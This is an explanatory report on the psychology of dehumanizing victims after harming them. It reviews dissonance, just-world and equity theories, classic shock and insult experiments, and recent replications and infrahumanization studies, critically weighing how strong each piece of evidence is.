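# Dehumanization as after-the-fact rationalization of harm

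## What it means to dehumanize someone after harming them

Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than fully human. Racist writers have likened Africans to apes and other peoples to dogs, rats or insects, and critics of modern medicine complain that doctors treat patients like defective machines. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam found the idea in writing on genocide, pornography, disability, computers and school testing, but that writing usually didn't explain clearly what dehumanizers take away from people.

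Psychologists connect dehumanization with violence in two ways. It can come before the harm, because someone who already regards a group as vermin has less to hold them back. Propaganda before a massacre seems to work this way. It can also come after the harm, when the person responsible decides that the victim feels or thinks less than other people do, because believing this makes what they did easier to live with. This report covers the second kind, which is a form of after-the-fact rationalization, meaning the adoption of a belief because it excuses something one has already done.

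A 1975 experiment illustrates dehumanization that precedes harm. Albert Bandura and two colleagues had volunteers supervise a team of problem solvers and punish poor work with electric shocks, which no one actually received. The researchers described the team in humanizing, animal-like or neutral terms. The supervisors punished the "animal" team more harshly than the humanized one, as Bandura recounts in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). To study rationalization, the researchers would have had to get the volunteers to harm the team first, and then measure how they viewed it.

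### Less than human in what sense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two approaches to defining dehumanization. The harms-based approach defines it as treating people in a way that harms their humanity, and the psychological approach defines it as thinking of them as less than human. Only the psychological definition is useful for studying what happens after harm, because if cruel treatment already counts as dehumanization, then harm leads to dehumanization by definition and there is nothing to test.

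Haslam proposed that people have two ideas of humanness. The first covers what separates humans from animals, namely refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. The second covers what people see as typical of human nature, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. When Haslam and colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on both, the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. This suggests that there are two ways to dehumanize someone. People who deny others the uniquely human traits see them as animal-like, often with disgust or contempt. People who deny others the traits of human nature see them as machine-like, cold and interchangeable, usually with indifference.

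Infrahumanization resembles the animal-like form of dehumanization but is milder. It means attributing fewer secondary emotions to another group than to one's own, and it doesn't require insulting anyone. Secondary emotions are those most people think only humans have, such as remorse, hope or nostalgia, whereas most people think animals also feel fear and surprise. Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, reasoned that people who favour their own group and believe that groups differ in essence will conclude that their own essence is better. Since certain emotions belong to that human essence, on this theory people should reserve them for their own group, including melancholy and guilt as much as hope. Vaes and Paladino (2004), in *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, report this pattern for groups of high and low status, even when the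 groups are not in conflict.

The line between the two kinds of emotion is less clear than the theory implies. Vaes and Paladino list love as secondary. But in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021), sixty people rated fifty-four emotion words, and their ratings placed love among the emotions shared with other animals.

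A more direct approach is to ask people about minds. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which respondents compared thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult man and woman, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God. Most surveys dealt with a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain. The eighteen capacities reduced to two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and includes self-control, memory, morality and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and very low in experience.

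How much respondents thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated far more strongly with the character's perceived agency (0.82) than with its perceived experience (0.22). The reverse was true of how painful they would find it to harm the character, which correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. These correlations are across thirteen very different characters, so they may not hold among the people someone meets at work. Still, they suggest that someone trying to excuse a harm would get the most relief from seeing the victim as less able to feel.

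### Disliking, blaming and denying a mind

In an invented case, an office building manager called Ruth cuts the pay of a night cleaner, Tomas, to meet a budget. Tomas then loses his flat.

Afterwards, Ruth may like Tomas less and think he is surly and a bit of a bore. This is derogation, a lowered opinion of someone's character or worth. It doesn't involve denying his capacity to think or feel, so Ruth can find Tomas boring and still believe that losing a home hurts him as much as it would hurt her.

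Ruth may also blame Tomas for not putting money aside. People blame a victim only if they think he has a fairly capable mind, so she has to credit him with what Gray and colleagues call agency.

Mind denial means rating a being as less able to feel or think than one otherwise would. Ruth denies Tomas some of his mind if she comes to believe that a man like him doesn't get attached to places and will hardly notice losing his flat. She may still be fond of him, as people are fond of a horse. If she instead tells herself that he will find another flat by Friday, she has lowered her estimate of the harm without denying him any of his mind.

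These reactions tend to occur together, which makes them hard to separate in data, as in infrahumanization research. The negative emotions in most of those studies are ones like remorse, regret and melancholy, which are unpleasant to feel but suggest good character. So a participant who doesn't attribute remorse to criminals may just dislike them.

Enock and colleagues tested this in thirteen experiments with 1,690 participants. The first six used the usual words and partly reproduced the usual result. Participants thought, for example, that child molesters feel less nostalgia and remorse than people with no criminal history. The researchers then replaced the negative words with antisocial ones, such as arrogance, contempt, scorn and schadenfreude, which people also associate with humans. Participants now attributed more of these emotions to the disliked groups than to their own. The apparent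 denial of human emotion had been a reluctance to say anything favourable about those groups. This is a serious problem for any study whose only evidence of dehumanization is that participants attribute less hope and remorse to others. Asking participants directly how much pain the victim can feel provides stronger evidence, though dislike could affect that answer too.

### Why harm might change beliefs about the victim

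Psychologists have four main explanations for why Ruth's view of Tomas might shift, and they disagree about whether she has to feel bad first.

The most famous explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of acting against one's beliefs. Leon Festinger introduced the theory in 1957. *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* (Greenwald and Ronis, 1978) quotes a definition in which two beliefs x and y are dissonant when "not-x follows from y". Ruth believes that she does not hurt people who have done her no wrong. It follows that she did not hurt Tomas, but she knows that she did. She can relieve the unease this causes by changing one of the beliefs. The flat is gone and she values her good opinion of herself, so the easiest change is to believe that Tomas barely felt it and that she therefore did not really hurt him.

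The pressure to dehumanize a victim should depend on what other excuses the person has for the harm. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the classic demonstration, from 1959. Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who received $1 for the lie later rated the task as more interesting, but those who received $20 did not. Unlike $20, $1 was not enough reason to lie, so the people who received it came to believe what they had said. If the same holds for harm, a person who acts under orders or for a large fee should have less need to think badly of the victim than a person who acts freely and for little money.

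Greenwald and Ronis point out that dissonance theory changed a good deal in its first twenty years. One of Festinger's original examples was a person standing in the rain who can see no sign of getting wet. Later theorists held that dissonance arises only when people are personally responsible for the conflict, typically because they caused a result they did not want, which rules out the rain example. The conflict was now between "I caused this" and "I am a good person", and the motive looked more like protecting self-esteem than keeping beliefs consistent. Rationalizing harm fits this later version much better. Part of the support for that version has weakened, however, because Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues found in *A multilab replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of cognitive dissonance* that free choice made no difference to how far attitudes moved.

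The theory also leaves a gap here, because it implies that something has to change without specifying what. Ruth could restore the pay, apologize, blame head office, or conclude that she is not such a good person after all.

According to Bandura, people monitor their conduct, compare it with their moral standards and condemn themselves when they fall short, but only when something activates those standards. Bandura calls the ways people turn off this self-blame "moral disengagement". They can make the act sound better by citing a noble purpose, using a euphemism or comparing it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to a superior or spread it over a group, or they can avoid looking at the damage. They can also blame or dehumanize the victim.

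According to Bandura, people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves, so most of the justifying happens before the act. But he also described a gradual slide, in which people start with milder acts that cause them some discomfort, reproach themselves less with repetition, and move on to acts they once found abhorrent. The thought that excuses one harmful act is then already in place before the next, and it becomes hard to say whether it is a rationalization of the first or a preparation for the second.

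Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. Seeing an innocent person suffer threatens that belief, even for onlookers who did nothing wrong. In his theory, onlookers explain the suffering by something the victim did or, if they can't find a misdeed, decide that the victim has little worth as a person.

In *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (Lerner and Simmons, 1966), 72 female students watched a video of a fellow student, really an actress, who seemed to receive painful shocks for mistakes in a learning task. The students then rated her on traits such as likability and maturity, and the researchers subtracted each student's rating of herself. Students who expected to watch a second round of shocks rated the victim 25.78 points below themselves on average. Those who had voted to give her a paid round without shocks, and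 knew the vote had passed, rated her only 5.07 points below. Students who had voted but didn't yet know the result were about as harsh as the first group, rating her 25.18 points below. Voting to help the victim therefore made students less harsh only if they knew she would be helped.

None of these students had caused the shocks, but they still disparaged the victim. The lowest ratings, 34 points below, came from nine observers who saw the victim agree to go on so that they could get their course credit. Lerner and Simmons took this as strong evidence of a need for justice, but those nine stood to gain from her pain and may have felt some responsibility for it. The ratings also concerned her appeal as a person and don't show that anyone thought her less able to feel.

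The last explanation doesn't require any distress. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes from their behavior, as an outsider would. Ruth notices that she cut Tomas's pay without feeling bad about it, and infers that she must not think it matters much to him. Bem offered the theory as a rival to dissonance. *Dissonance and self-perception*, a 1977 review by Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, proposed instead that self-perception explains acts that roughly fit what a person already thinks, and dissonance explains acts that go against it. A manager who never gave cleaners much thought could arrive at mind denial by simple inference, while one who knew and respected Tomas would get there, if at all, through a bad conscience.

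### What a convincing test must show

Any of the four processes could leave Ruth with the same low opinion of Tomas, and so could a prejudice she already held. To show that people dehumanize their victims to excuse themselves, a study has to establish four things.

1. The harm came first. The surest way is to assign people at random to do harm or not, and to measure their view of the victim afterwards. Historical evidence is weaker here, because the records seldom reveal what perpetrators thought beforehand. There is an awkward middle case as well. In research on Israelis and an ultraorthodox group that Haslam reviews, Naomi Struch and Shalom Schwartz argued that the mere motive to harm a group can lead people to deny its members moral sensibility, and so remove the inhibition against acting. Such a belief serves as an excuse, yet it precedes the deed.

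2. Responsibility matters, and not just knowledge of the suffering. After Lerner and Simmons, a study needs a comparison group who know about the same suffering and had no part in it. For harm by one's group, the relevant notion is collective responsibility, the sense that the group caused the harm even if one did not do so oneself. Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, report that people infrahumanized the victims of mass killing only when they perceived such responsibility.

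3. Perceived mind fell, and not only liking. The measure should ask about feeling and thinking directly, and keep experience apart from agency, because a person who blames the victim may raise one while lowering the other, and a combined score would then hide both changes. If the measure relies on emotions, it should include some nasty ones.

4. The change reduced guilt. Without this, self-perception explains the result just as well. It is also the hardest of the four to show, because the people who feel guiltiest have the most reason to dehumanize, and if dehumanizing works they then feel less guilty. The two tendencies can cancel out, so that a single measurement finds no relation between guilt and dehumanization even when one is relieving the other. Castano and Giner-Sorolla did find no relation: guilt and infrahumanization both went up, independently. To settle the matter researchers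 would need to measure guilt before and after the change in belief, or prevent the change and see whether the guilt persists.

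## Experiments in which people insulted or shocked a stranger

In 1960 the psychologists Keith Davis and Edward Jones published an experiment in which each student gave a stranger a harsh evaluation that did not reflect the student's real opinion of him. Some students believed they could choose whether to deliver it, while others were given no choice. Some also expected a chance to take the insult back afterwards by telling the stranger they hadn't meant it, while the rest knew they would not get one.

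Crossing the two conditions gives four groups, and dissonance theory predicts that only one of them will come to think less of the stranger. Students who had no choice can tell themselves that the experimenter made them do it, so the insult reflects little on their character. Students who expect to take the insult back can undo the act without changing their opinion of the stranger. Davis and Jones noted that dissonance researchers had largely ignored this second option. Students who chose to insult him and cannot undo it have neither option, and the easiest thing left for them to change is their view of him.

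As predicted, students who had chosen to deliver the insult and could not take it back lowered their opinion of the stranger the most. All four groups had insulted him, so the harm alone cannot explain the difference between them. Few of the later experiments have such a good comparison. But the conclusion from this comparison depends on free choice having the effect described in dissonance theory.

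Part of the effect of taking the insult back may have a simpler explanation, which is that people are kinder about someone they expect to meet. Schopler and Stokols had 128 female students read a clinical file about a woman whose misfortune they had nothing to do with, and those who expected to meet her rated her more favourably. But if this fully explained the insult experiment, expecting to meet the stranger should have improved opinions of the stranger just as much among students who had no choice.

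### Making amends and expecting revenge

Other researchers explained the same behavior in terms of fairness. According to equity theory, people feel distress when what each person gets out of a relationship is out of proportion to what each puts in. Someone who gives a partner painful shocks has upset that balance, and can restore it by compensating the partner or by suffering something themselves. They can also restore it only in their own mind. *Derogation of a victim*, an entry in the online theory directory TheoryHub, describes how the harm-doer devalues what the victim contributed, which makes the victim's poor outcome seem fair.

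In a 1968 experiment by Ellen Berscheid, David Boye and Elaine Walster, participants gave another person electric shocks, and some of them expected the victim to shock them in return. Participants who expected no retaliation thought less of the victim afterwards than those who expected it. On the equity account, the coming shocks would restore fairness, so participants who expected them had no need to disparage the victim. The result is also compatible with dissonance theory, since people who expect to suffer for what they did have less to justify. It fits less well with the idea that people simply dislike whoever they have hurt, and even less well with ordinary self-interest, which would give people more reason to resent someone who was about to shock them.

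Compensation seems to appeal to harm-doers mainly when it matches the damage. In one experiment, members of women's church auxiliaries played a game in which they caused a fellow church member to lose books of trading stamps. In a second game they could award her a bonus, and they were more likely to do so when it covered the loss exactly than when it was too small or too large. If this holds more widely, people should be most tempted to disparage a victim when they can't fully repair the harm, as is true of most serious harms.

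### Self-esteem and electric shocks

In 1964 David Glass published an experiment on whether people's opinion of themselves affects how they see someone they have shocked. Elliot Aronson later generalized the idea behind it. *Cognitive dissonance as a function of self‐esteem and logical inconsistency* recounts his 1969 suggestion that saying something one doesn't believe causes dissonance because it is an indecent act by someone who likes to think of themselves as decent. A person who already has a low opinion of themselves should feel less dissonance, so Glass raised some participants' self-esteem and lowered that of others before they gave the shocks, and varied whether they had a choice. Participants with raised self-esteem who had chosen to give the shocks lowered their liking for the victim the most.

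If Glass was right, people who feel good about themselves are no less likely to disparage someone they have hurt, and may be more likely to. The finding also favours the later version of dissonance theory over Festinger's original.

Glass also found that participants who gave more shocks had more negative views of the people who received them, according to *The Effects of Cognitive Dissonance on Interpersonal Perception and Reassertion* (Jones and Ince, 2001). On its own this would be weak evidence, because participants who came to dislike the victim during the session might have given more shocks as a result. It helps that Glass measured attitudes both before and after.

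Jones and Ince then ran their own experiment to look for a link between dissonance and how much people like someone else. Students at a New Jersey college wrote essays against spending on disabled students, either by choice or on instruction, and believed that administrators would read them. Each student then read an essay on the same subject, supposedly by another student, and rated its author. The level of dissonance made no overall difference to how much they liked the author. A three-way interaction just reached statistical significance, but when Jones and Ince compared the eight groups, they found no reliable differences. This is only a loose test of the idea, because the students had not harmed the author they rated. The experiment was also small, with 79 students across eight conditions.

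### Stigmatized victims and obedient subjects

Outside the laboratory, people who suffer harm often belong to groups that others already look down on. To study this, Irwin Katz, David Glass and Sheldon Cohen had white participants give strong or mild shocks to a man who was either Black or white. Participants who gave the Black man strong shocks lowered their opinion of their victim more than the other participants did. Katz and his colleagues thought this came from ambivalence, because many white people felt both sympathy for Black people and hostility towards them. In their view, sympathy made hurting a Black man especially uncomfortable, and hostility gave participants a ready way to justify it.

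*The Scapegoating of Stigmatized Victims*, a chapter on this line of research, states an assumption it shares with the earlier experiments, that denigrating the victim makes a harmful act seem more justified and that harm-doers who feel more discomfort will denigrate more. Different researchers had called this discomfort guilt, dissonance or distress over inequity.

Greater discomfort can also make people more helpful. In *Harm-doing and victim's racial or orthopedic stigma as determinants of helping behavior*, Katz, Glass and colleagues (1979) used the ambivalence theory to predict that people who had accidentally harmed someone would be more likely to do the victim a favour if the victim was stigmatized. The first of their three experiments supported this prediction. Both results can be true, since a person might denigrate a victim on a questionnaire and help when asked for a favour. But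 a theory that predicts more of whichever response the researchers offer is hard to disprove. It also doesn't predict which response people would choose when both are available, as they usually are in ordinary life.

The best-known shock experiments are Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. An experimenter ordered participants to give increasingly strong shocks to a man who kept making mistakes in a learning task. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram wrote in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that many participants devalued the man as a result of acting against him. Comments like "He was so stupid and stubborn he deserved to get shocked" were common.

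This remark is weak evidence that harming someone leads to contempt for them, though people often cite it for that purpose. No comparison group watched the same man make the same mistakes without shocking him, so some participants may have called him stupid simply because he kept getting the answers wrong. The remark also fits poorly with dissonance theory, because obedient participants already had an excuse in the experimenter's orders. Perhaps the excuse didn't satisfy them, since nothing physically stopped them from leaving.

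The comment also mixes two attitudes towards the man's mind. Calling him stupid means thinking less of his ability to reason, but calling him stubborn and deserving credits him with a will and holds him responsible for his own pain. It doesn't suggest that he felt the shocks any less.

### Onlookers who had hurt no one

An explanation based on guilt has to account for people who disparage a victim when they have nothing to feel guilty about. In the experiment by Lerner and Simmons described earlier, students who only watched a woman receive shocks still rated her well below themselves, although the researchers had taken care to keep them from feeling responsible for what happened to her. The harshest ratings were also well below those in earlier work with the same scales, where students tended to rate other people slightly above themselves and rated even someone who had done them some harm,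 on average, no more than 10 points below.

The students' comments suggest that some of them directed their disapproval at the experiment rather than the victim. Of the 72 students, 65 left comments that were clearly positive or negative. Those who condemned the experiment rated the victim an average of 5.16 points below themselves, whereas those who commented favourably rated her 24.35 points below. Lerner and Simmons concluded that the students could decide either that the situation was unjust or that the woman deserved it. The students who objected may just have been kinder people who would have rated anyone more generously. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that students rated the victim harshly simply because watching her suffer put them in a bad mood, since those who disliked the situation most were the least harsh about her.

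These results matter most for experiments that did not compare people who were more and less responsible for the harm. Milgram's participants knew that the man was in pain, and perhaps that knowledge alone lowered their opinion of him. The same problem affects comparisons between strong and mild shocks, because people who give strong shocks also witness more suffering. It affects Davis and Jones's experiment much less. All of their students knew about the same insult, so a need to believe in a just world does not explain why those who had a choice were harsher.

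Bystanders may bear some guilt too. Lerner and Simmons acknowledged that their students could have stopped the shocks by openly rebelling against the experimenter, and none of them did. In another experiment, by Lerner and Gail Matthews, two students drew lots to decide who would get the shocks. Students rated their partner lower when their own draw had left her with the shocks than when she had drawn the shocks herself. Lerner read this as a defence of the belief in a just world. Schopler and Stokols objected that the draw had implicated the student in her partner's bad luck, since one could escape the shocks only if the other got them.

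The study with the clinical file was meant to test students who had no part in the woman's suffering. The file portrayed her as either innocent or responsible for her misfortune, and her suffering as either severe or mild. The students did not rate the innocent woman lower than the responsible one, contrary to what Lerner's theory predicts. They did think less of her when her suffering was severe. So people can look down on someone whose suffering they had no part in, but the need to explain away an innocent person's pain may not be the reason.

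Later research makes the finding that bystanders derogate victims look less dependable. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) is the first meta-analysis of this effect and pools 55 results. Derogation was greater in studies where the suffering was vivid and seemed real than in studies with less emotional impact. The older studies were also the more vivid ones, so the effects of age and impact were hard to separate. Dawtry and colleagues therefore ran two new experiments and found that a more affecting situation did increase derogation. In *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?* (2024), Rawlings, Cook and colleagues suggest that the tendency is weakening and may even be turning into admiration for victims. If attitudes to victims have changed that much, experiments from the 1960s may not be a good guide to how harm-doers would react today either.

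### The replication of free choice

Dissonance researchers later varied free choice in many other experiments. In most of these, students wrote an essay arguing for something they opposed instead of insulting someone. The experimenter either asked them to write it and stressed that they could refuse, or simply told them to write it. Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance.

In 2024 Vaidis and colleagues published the largest test of cognitive dissonance so far. They based it on a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students to argue for a campus alcohol ban. That experiment had ten students per condition and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, many times larger than is usual in social psychology. Two meta-analyses of similar experiments had found average effects of 0.51 and 0.81, which are still large.

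Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis. The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. At nearly all of the laboratories, two groups wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee that would make a recommendation. In one of these groups, the experimenter reminded students that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the other, the experimenter told students to begin. The third group freely agreed to write about other topics that future committees might look into.

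The reminder made students feel freer to refuse. Those who received it rated their freedom at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for students who had been given no option. But it had no effect on their attitudes. On a scale where 9 meant strong agreement with the fee increase, students who had chosen to argue for it averaged 2.60 and those told to do so averaged 2.66. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the direction opposite to the theory's prediction, and the confidence interval extended only to 0.04 in the predicted direction.

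Both groups who argued for higher fees ended up somewhat less opposed to them than the students who wrote about something else. So people can change their minds to match what they have just done, but in this experiment it made no difference whether they had done it freely. One reason may be that people are convinced by some of the arguments they have to think up, which can happen without any discomfort. A person who has just listed a stranger's faults might come to believe in them in the same way.

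In criticizing the replication, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who acted on instruction rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and the two groups would then be too alike to compare. Members of the replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher perceived freedom in the group that was supposed to lack it, and that researchers had still counted those studies as support for the theory.

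Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues warned against reading this as cause and effect, because students who strongly opposed the fee increase might have felt less free when writing in favour of it and would also have been harder to persuade. They accepted that perceptions of choice may have changed since the 1980s, partly because consent forms now emphasise the right to refuse more.

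They also listed about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, going back to 1967. Most had fewer than 25 people per condition, and many had about ten. None had registered its plans in advance. With samples this small, chance alone can produce large differences, and if journals mainly publish the successes, the published effects will be larger than the real ones.

Excluding people who refuse adds to the problem. Researchers have traditionally dropped participants who won't write the essay or who write it the wrong way, as Jones and Ince did with 17 of their 97 students. Those participants probably hold the strongest views and are the hardest to sway, so removing them makes attitude change look more common than it is. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis. In an insult experiment, the people who refuse when given a choice probably most dislike hurting others or most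 like the stranger. Leaving them out would make the group that had a choice look harsher even if nobody's opinion had changed.

These results don't directly refute Davis and Jones, because no one in the 39 laboratories hurt a person they had just met, and writing an essay about fees may not threaten people's sense of being decent the way insulting someone does. Researchers have since adapted the essay task for the language model GPT-4o, but no one has run a comparably large replication with a human victim, which would bear more directly on the question. The best-controlled evidence that guilt makes people derogate their victims therefore still depends on an effect of free choice that did not appear in its largest test.

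### Liking the victim less

Even if the classic results are sound, they concern derogation rather than mind denial. Davis and Jones, Glass, and Katz and his colleagues examined how favourably people regarded the victim, and Lerner and Simmons examined the same thing among onlookers.

The design of these experiments may have pushed people towards derogating the victim. The students who watched the woman on videotape saw her cry out in pain, so they would have found it difficult to believe that she hardly felt the shocks. They could find fault with her character much more easily, because they knew almost nothing about her. Someone who harms people at a distance, or harms a being that cannot complain, might find it easier to deny that the victim feels much.

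A thesis at California State University, Sacramento, directly tested whether people dehumanize someone after aggressing against them. The researcher told 113 participants that they were in a study of taste preferences and first impressions with a partner from the university's business college, who did not actually exist. Some participants aggressed against this partner and others did not. The researcher also reminded some participants of their moral identity (their view of themselves as moral people) and presented the partner to some as a Republican. If people dehumanize to relieve dissonance, participants who had aggressed should have seen the partner as less human, especially when reminded of their moral identity.

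They did not, and none of the other predictions was supported. The researcher suggested that participants may have been suspicious of the set-up. Someone who doubts that the partner is real has no reason to feel guilty, and so has nothing to rationalize. The sample was also small, with eight conditions and only about 14 people in each. Comparing everyone who aggressed with everyone who didn't would give two groups of roughly 56. Groups of that size would detect a moderate effect most of the time but could easily miss a small one.

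## Reminders of killing done by one's own group

Psychologists can't ask people to take part in a massacre, so to study how people see the victims of very serious harm, they have reminded participants of killing that their own group did, sometimes centuries ago. Although these participants did none of the killing, people can feel guilty about what their country or ancestors did. If dehumanization relieves guilt, a reminder of collective responsibility should make participants see the victims as less human. In most of this research, psychologists tried to measure how human the victims seemed and not just how likable, which is an advantage over the shock experiments.

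### Aliens, Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans

In Castano and Giner-Sorolla's first study, participants read a scenario in which humans either were or were not responsible for killing a large number of extraterrestrials. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how much the aliens experienced each of 59 emotions. Because the species was imaginary, participants had no existing grudges against it or stereotypes about it. They attributed uniquely human emotions to the aliens less when humans were responsible for the killing.

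In the other two experiments, which used real history, British participants rated Aboriginal Australians and white Americans rated Native Americans. Participants again infrahumanized the victims more when the researchers had made them aware of the mass killing, provided they saw their own group as responsible. The three experiments became the standard evidence that infrahumanization follows harm. Scopus lists at least 381 later publications that cite Castano and Giner-Sorolla.

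The simpler of two ways to compute infrahumanization from ratings like these is to average the ratings for emotions that people share with animals, then subtract the average for uniquely human emotions. Suppose that participants who read nothing about killing give a group 3.4 for shared emotions and 3.2 for uniquely human ones, and that participants reminded of the killing give 3.4 and 2.8. The gap is 0.6 instead of 0.2, so the reminder has increased infrahumanization. That conclusion depends on the difference between the two gaps, which statisticians call an interaction. If the reminder had lowered both ratings equally, the victims would seem less emotional in general but no less human in the theory's sense.

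The second method, which Castano and Giner-Sorolla used, treats each emotion as a data point instead of sorting the emotions into categories. It compares participants' ratings of the emotions with scores from earlier research, in which people had judged how unique to humans each emotion is. If the more uniquely human emotions get lower ratings, the line through the points slopes down, and a steeper downward slope means more infrahumanization.

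The change in slope between conditions is more informative than a negative slope by itself. In the second experiment, the slope was negative in every condition, including those that should not have made anyone feel responsible. Participants had not rated their own group, so they may have thought that all people feel remorse less often than joy.

The evidence for that change was not very strong. Psychologists normally call a result significant when p, the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no real effect, is below .05. The crucial interaction met that standard in the second experiment but not in the one with aliens, where Castano and Giner-Sorolla reported it as p < .06. Both experiments used fairly small samples of psychology undergraduates.

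The results for guilt are harder to reconcile with the theory. Collective guilt and infrahumanization both rose, but they were unrelated. If infrahumanization relieved guilt in any simple way, the people who infrahumanized most should have felt the least guilty.

A real effect could still produce this result. One participant's guilt might rise to 8 on a ten-point scale, then fall to 5 once she decides that the victims felt little. Another's guilt might reach only 5 without her ever thinking less of the victims. Both would have the same guilt score but very different views of the victims.

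Castano and Giner-Sorolla proposed that infrahumanization helps people recover their composure when something threatens their view of themselves, and that they may do other things at the same time, such as making reparations. This would explain how both could rise together, because a person can believe that the victims' descendants are owed money and also that the victims felt less than Europeans do. But if guilt remains high, the benefit of infrahumanizing is unclear. The researchers would need to show that people who infrahumanize feel calmer or think better of themselves afterwards than people who don't.

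### Bosnian Muslims and Indigenous Chileans

*What do I care?* (Cehajic, Brown and Gonzalez, 2009) reports two experiments. One was about the war of 1992 to 1995 in Bosnia. Its 158 Serbian participants rated Bosnian Muslims, and the researchers reminded some of them of their group's responsibility for the genocide. The other was about the treatment of Indigenous people in Chile. Its 124 participants, Chileans of European descent, rated Indigenous Chileans after reading material that blamed the harm either on their group or on individuals.

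Participants rated sixteen emotions. Eight were uniquely human, four of them pleasant (tenderness, hope, admiration and love) and four unpleasant (remorse, guilt, shame and resentment). The other eight were shared with animals, four of them pleasant (happiness, pleasure, euphoria and joy) and four unpleasant (sadness, disgust, anger and fear). In both countries, participants reminded of their group's responsibility attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims.

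Cehajic and colleagues mainly studied empathy, and found that the reminder affected it in two opposite ways. It led people to accept their group's responsibility, which was associated with more empathy for the victims, but also to infrahumanize the victims, which was associated with less. The two effects could therefore cancel out, leaving overall empathy unchanged. This resembles the earlier finding that guilt and infrahumanization rose together, and it might explain why teaching people about their country's crimes has mixed results.

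However, the evidence for the infrahumanizing half is thin. The interaction between the reminder and the type of emotion was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = .08 in one and .83 in the other). A p-value of .83 means that such data would be unsurprising if the reminder had no special effect on uniquely human emotions. The researchers still compared the conditions on uniquely human emotions alone and reported the differences they had predicted. Statisticians advise against this because, if one compares enough pairs of averages after the overall test has failed, some will differ in the expected direction by chance. The samples were also narrow, with psychology undergraduates in one experiment and teenagers at a single secondary school in the other.

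Another problem with the Bosnian experiment is that the other participants got no reminder of responsibility, so the two groups may have differed in how much they were thinking about the suffering as well as in how responsible they felt. The first difference alone might well change how people rate the emotions of genocide victims.

### Lagos and the garment factories

The largest test so far is *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York. It reports three preregistered studies, each with 252 British adults. The first and third concerned residents of Lagos, Nigeria, whom climate change is already harming. The second concerned textile workers who make cheap clothes under exploitative conditions.

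Each study had three groups of 84 people. In the first study, two groups read the same four paragraphs about what climate change is doing to Lagos. One group then read about how much people in the UK contribute to climate change, and the other read about how much multinational oil companies contribute. The third group read about life in Lagos with no mention of harm. The crucial comparison is between the first two groups, whose readings differed only in who was to blame. The readings changed how responsible people felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who read about British emissions rated UK citizens' responsibility at 63.2, and those who read about oil companies rated it at 44.2.

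Participants then rated how typically residents of Lagos feel the same sixteen emotions that Cehajic and colleagues had used, again from 0 to 100. These were the average ratings in the first study:

| Emotions | UK residents to blame | Oil companies to blame | No harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human, pleasant | 53.9 | 50.7 | 64.8 |
| Uniquely human, unpleasant | 43.6 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
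| Shared with animals, pleasant | 52.4 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| Shared with animals, unpleasant | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.1 |

If responsibility made people infrahumanize the victims, the uniquely human emotions should be lower in the first column than in the second. The unpleasant ones were 1.2 points lower, which could easily be chance, and the pleasant ones were 3.2 points higher, which could also be chance.

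Participants who read about harm rated the shared emotions about 11 points higher on average than the uniquely human ones, compared with only about 4 points higher among those who read nothing about harm (last column). The gap was almost the same when oil companies were to blame. Without the oil-company group, the researchers could have wrongly concluded that feeling responsible had increased infrahumanization. The wider gap came from a 25-point rise in ratings of sadness, disgust, anger and fear, which people suffering from climate change presumably do feel.

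The results for textile workers were similar. Participants who had read that British shoppers were complicit gave the workers 50.2 for unpleasant uniquely human emotions, and those who had read about negligent company bosses gave them 49.4. For pleasant uniquely human emotions, the two groups gave 32.6 and 28.9. Participants who had read about harm thought the workers felt more unpleasant emotions and fewer pleasant ones, whoever was responsible, both for uniquely human emotions and for those shared with animals.

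Brennan and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to assess whether they had found no difference because there was none or because their studies were too small to detect it. For unpleasant uniquely human emotions, the data were more than five times as likely if responsibility made no difference as if it did. For pleasant ones, the ratio was only about two and a half, which is weak support for no difference. Based on the confidence intervals, responsibility could have lowered ratings of unpleasant uniquely human emotions by as much as 7 points in the first study or 5 in the second, so the data count against a large effect but can't exclude a small one.

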